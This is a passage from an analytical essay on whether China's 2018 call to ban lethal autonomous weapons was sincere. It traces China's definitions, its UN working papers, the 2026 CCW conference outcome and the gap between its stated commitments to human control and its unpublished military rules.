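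American officials were less candid about their own rules. In 2016 the deputy secretary of defence promised that there would "always be a man in the loop" in decisions over life and death. The Pentagon's directive does not contain that phrase, and a spokesperson advised against describing it as a requirement. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not define, and three senior officials can approve weapons outside its ordinary limits. It does contain one fairly firm rule, more specific than anything China had published: a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not select new targets by itself if it loses contact with its operator.

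The United States and Russia were both developing autonomous weapons. One Pentagon programme was to produce drones that could, with minimal supervision, find targets, engage them under set rules and call on nearby drones for help. The Russian gun maker Kalashnikov announced in 2017 that it had built a combat module with a neural network that identifies targets and makes decisions, although by 2019 the module did not seem to be on the market. The Lieber Institute article notes that the major powers generally share little about the autonomous weapons they are building. Kania found no clear evidence that the Chinese military was more inclined than other militaries to take humans out of decisions.

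The campaigners preferred China's qualified support to an honest refusal. They welcomed the call the day China made it, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020) still lists China among 30 states that had supported a ban. This was reasonable because the coalition could not know a government's motives, but it could quote a public commitment back to Chinese diplomats at every later meeting. But by listing China as a supporter, the campaigners risked lending credibility to a definition that would leave almost every autonomous weapon legal.

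## What China has said and done since 2018

After 2018, China could have given evidence that it meant its call for a ban by widening its definition to cover weapons that armies want, backing negotiations when other states offered them, publishing rules for its own forces, or holding back some of its own development. Each of these steps would have required China to give up more than the call itself did, which was almost nothing.

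### The definition

China's fullest account of its definition since 2018 is a working paper it gave the Group of Governmental Experts in July 2022. In it, China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has nearly the same five characteristics China listed in 2018: lethality, no human control, no means of termination, indiscriminate killing and self-taught abilities. An acceptable weapon may have "a high degree of autonomy", but humans always control it and can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the law of war.

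Some weapons, such as an underwater drone that attacks only warships but that people cannot suspend, fall into neither class. The drone is not indiscriminate, so it lacks one of the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, but people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon. If China meant that states should ban everything outside the acceptable class, it greatly widened its proposal in 2022, because every weapon that people cannot suspend would become illegal. The proposal hardly changed if it bans only weapons with all five characteristics. China probably meant this narrower ban, because it suggested a treaty only for weapons with all five and warned in the same paper that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence.

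China also wrote that the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon "include but [are] not limited to" the five. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be unacceptable, adding a sixth would narrow the ban, even though the wording seems to allow a broader one.

China may have made one real change in 2022, when it proposed a legal instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", whereas in 2018 it had proposed prohibiting only their use. However, its model was again the blinding laser protocol, which does not ban development. The English text is also an unofficial translation, so the wording may not mean much.

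China wanted each country to choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, "based on their own national situation". A government would then decide for itself whether its drone swarm was under human control. China also asked the Group to distinguish offensive from defensive autonomous weapons, and weapons that attack equipment from weapons that attack people. It did not say which kinds should be treated more leniently, but a swarm that attacks radars would presumably count as a weapon against equipment.

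China has since added a demand, absent from its 2018 list, for human control over the many weapons its ban would not cover. But it left enforcement to the countries that own those weapons.

### Conditions for a treaty

China kept calling for rules after 2018. In October 2019 it called for a legally binding instrument on fully autonomous lethal weapons. In December 2021 its arms control envoy, Li Song, presented a paper on military AI at the sixth of the Convention's review conferences, which member states hold about every five years. According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, Li opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty.

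Critics replied that the paper would not stop China from building weapons that choose their own targets. They were right, but the paper covered military AI in general, and seven months later China proposed banning one class of autonomous weapons.

In 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. China abstained. The resolution did not open negotiations or bind anyone, so a government eager for a treaty had little reason to abstain. China may have wanted to keep the subject in the Convention, which it regularly describes as the most appropriate forum. It can block a decision there but not in the General Assembly, which decides by majority.

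In 2023 the Convention's member states also gave the Group the new task of drafting elements of an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature", that is, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2025 Brazil had said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to negotiate from, and a year later the number of countries had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

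China was more cautious. In its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" and wanted states first to agree on a working description of the weapons and what the rules would cover. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the Convention's annual meeting that November, supported only further discussion under the existing mandate.

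As far as the campaigners reported, China's call in April 2018 had carried no such condition. The condition goes back to at least 2016, when China asked for a definition first, and it is fairly reasonable because states can hardly ban a weapon they cannot describe. But only China can say when conditions are mature enough for China, so the promise has no set date.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

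Part of China's condition was met in September 2026. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the Group adopted a report by consensus in a session that ran into the early hours of Saturday 5 September. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, presented it the following week at a meeting to prepare for the seventh review conference. As the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records, the agreed elements include:

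- a shared description of lethal autonomous weapons;
- a statement that the law of war applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of human judgment and control;
- steps to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

In den Bosch said the result was not any single delegation's preferred outcome, so China probably accepted a description of the weapons that differed from its own. The text was not binding, and the Group recommended that the conference endorse the elements without prejudice to later talks.

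Austria was disappointed and complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had forced deletions and some fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted the conference to open negotiations on a protocol, and warned that another mandate for discussion would resolve nothing. Sri Lanka asked for an explicit mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans, and wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion.

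China spoke straight after Austria and did not take up its request. It welcomed the report, supported the continued development of rules within the Convention, and hoped that the conference would agree by consensus on a mandate acceptable to all. In its general statement to the same meeting, China favoured new rules for emerging technologies. Neither statement mentioned a ban or a binding treaty. China was therefore closer to supporting a treaty than Russia, which wanted no new rules, but much less supportive than Austria. China and Russia differed less on human control. Russia told the meeting that states should choose their own methods of control, which is roughly what China had proposed in 2022 for acceptable weapons.

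The conference opened on 16 November and soon ran into a dispute over observers' rights. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributed the dispute to Russia. At the September meeting, Russia had already asked that observer organisations speak only after states on each item.

Delegates had to decide whether to start negotiating new rules and whether those rules should be binding. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The group's director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that only about a dozen countries opposed one, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

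The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted to prohibit any autonomous weapon that targets people or whose workings and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. His proposal would ban a weapon that targets soldiers, even if it could tell them from civilians, and might well ban an underwater drone that nobody can recall. China's five criteria would permit both weapons.

The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). On 21 November, a day after the conference was due to end, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text. That is much less time than the United States proposed, but governments left open whether the text would be legally binding, which protects states that do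 not want a treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down and blamed opposition from big arms producers "like the US and Russia".

Neither CNA's summary nor van Rooijen named China as an opponent, although both gave only examples of opponents. China also let the decision pass, but so did the United States and Russia, so this is weak evidence of support. As in 2018, China could stay on good terms with supporters of a treaty while other powers resisted one.

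China has generally been more favourable to negotiations than the other two powers, but less favourable than its 2018 call implied. If it had wanted only to slow its rivals, it would have had good reason to press for a binding treaty with a narrow definition as soon as the Group had agreed on the elements. It did not do so in September. This is slight evidence against deception and fits hedging better, since a hedging government would wait to see what its rivals accept.

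### Human control as a promise and as a rule

While the delegates were meeting in Geneva, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent described the agreement in more than one way, saying that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

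These promises differ a great deal. The narrow version would permit nearly every autonomous weapon in development. A general's order to begin a major operation would count as human involvement, even if thousands of drones then picked their own targets, and an attack by a single swarm may not be a major operation. The broad version could rule out the swarm, depending on what "involved" means. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent, an American official, was describing what he called a major achievement of Trump's trip, so his account is poor evidence of what Xi believed he had accepted.

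China has made the same promise on its own. In October 2024 its foreign ministry published a statement that weapons using AI should remain under human control, and in March 2026 its defence ministry said the same when it criticised the Pentagon. Both statements are about what all countries should do, and neither sets rules for Chinese officers on which weapons need approval, who gives it, or what to do when a drone loses contact with its operator.

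The Pentagon answers some of these questions in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Senior officials must review and approve some kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces field them. The directive's central standard is vague, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. But outsiders can read it and ask whether a particular weapon complies.

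China had published nothing comparable by 2023, as Zeng told the House of Lords, and its later statements to the UN do not mention such a rule, even where one would have helped its case. The 2025 working paper, for example, lists only principles, position papers and participation in meetings as China's contributions to the governance of military AI. China may have secret rules, since the Communist Party wants to control its army, but such rules cannot reassure a rival.

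China has not published a rule on autonomous weapons, although it proposed in 2022 that countries adopt such measures. Publishing one would have shown that China was willing to let others hold it to what it has said about human control. It would not have shown that China supported a ban, since the United States has published a rule and still resists a treaty.

### Development

China has changed its language on development more than its language on use. In 2018 it reserved the right to develop autonomous weapons. Its 2022 paper said that countries "need to enhance self-restraint on research and development activities", and in October 2025 the foreign ministry again urged countries to restrain the development of AI weapons. Neither text sets a limit or names a weapon that China has given up.

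Less than two months before the 2025 statement, the Chinese military displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and large underwater vehicles at a parade in Beijing on 3 September. The parade showed that China was investing in uncrewed weapons, but it revealed very little about their autonomy. An uncrewed aircraft that needs an operator's approval for every shot looks the same to spectators as one that needs none, and its software can change after the parade.

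The underwater vehicles are the most interesting case because radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a commander cannot easily reach a submerged vehicle. China said in 2022 that humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. If it arms these vehicles and lets them attack while out of contact, they will fail that test. If it leaves the decision to a commander, as Chinese researchers said in 2019 that it would for the time being, the vehicles must surface, trail an antenna or use slow acoustic links to get permission. Either choice would be much better evidence of China's intentions than its statements in Geneva, but navies do not publish how they make firing decisions for their submarines.

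Outside assessments have the same limit. In 2020 Kania had no direct evidence that China had fielded an AI weapon, but that does not show that China has held back. Unless China announced the cancellation, outsiders could not distinguish a programme it cancelled on principle from one it kept secret.

The Beijing Institute of Technology's training of weapons designers has grown from one experimental class into a permanent degree. In the 2022 paper, China also wrote that people who develop autonomous weapons must have "comprehensive and systematic training" and observe ethics and the relevant laws. Adding a course on the law of war to the degree, whose 2019 plan listed none, would be an easy way for China to follow its own advice and would not delay weapons development.
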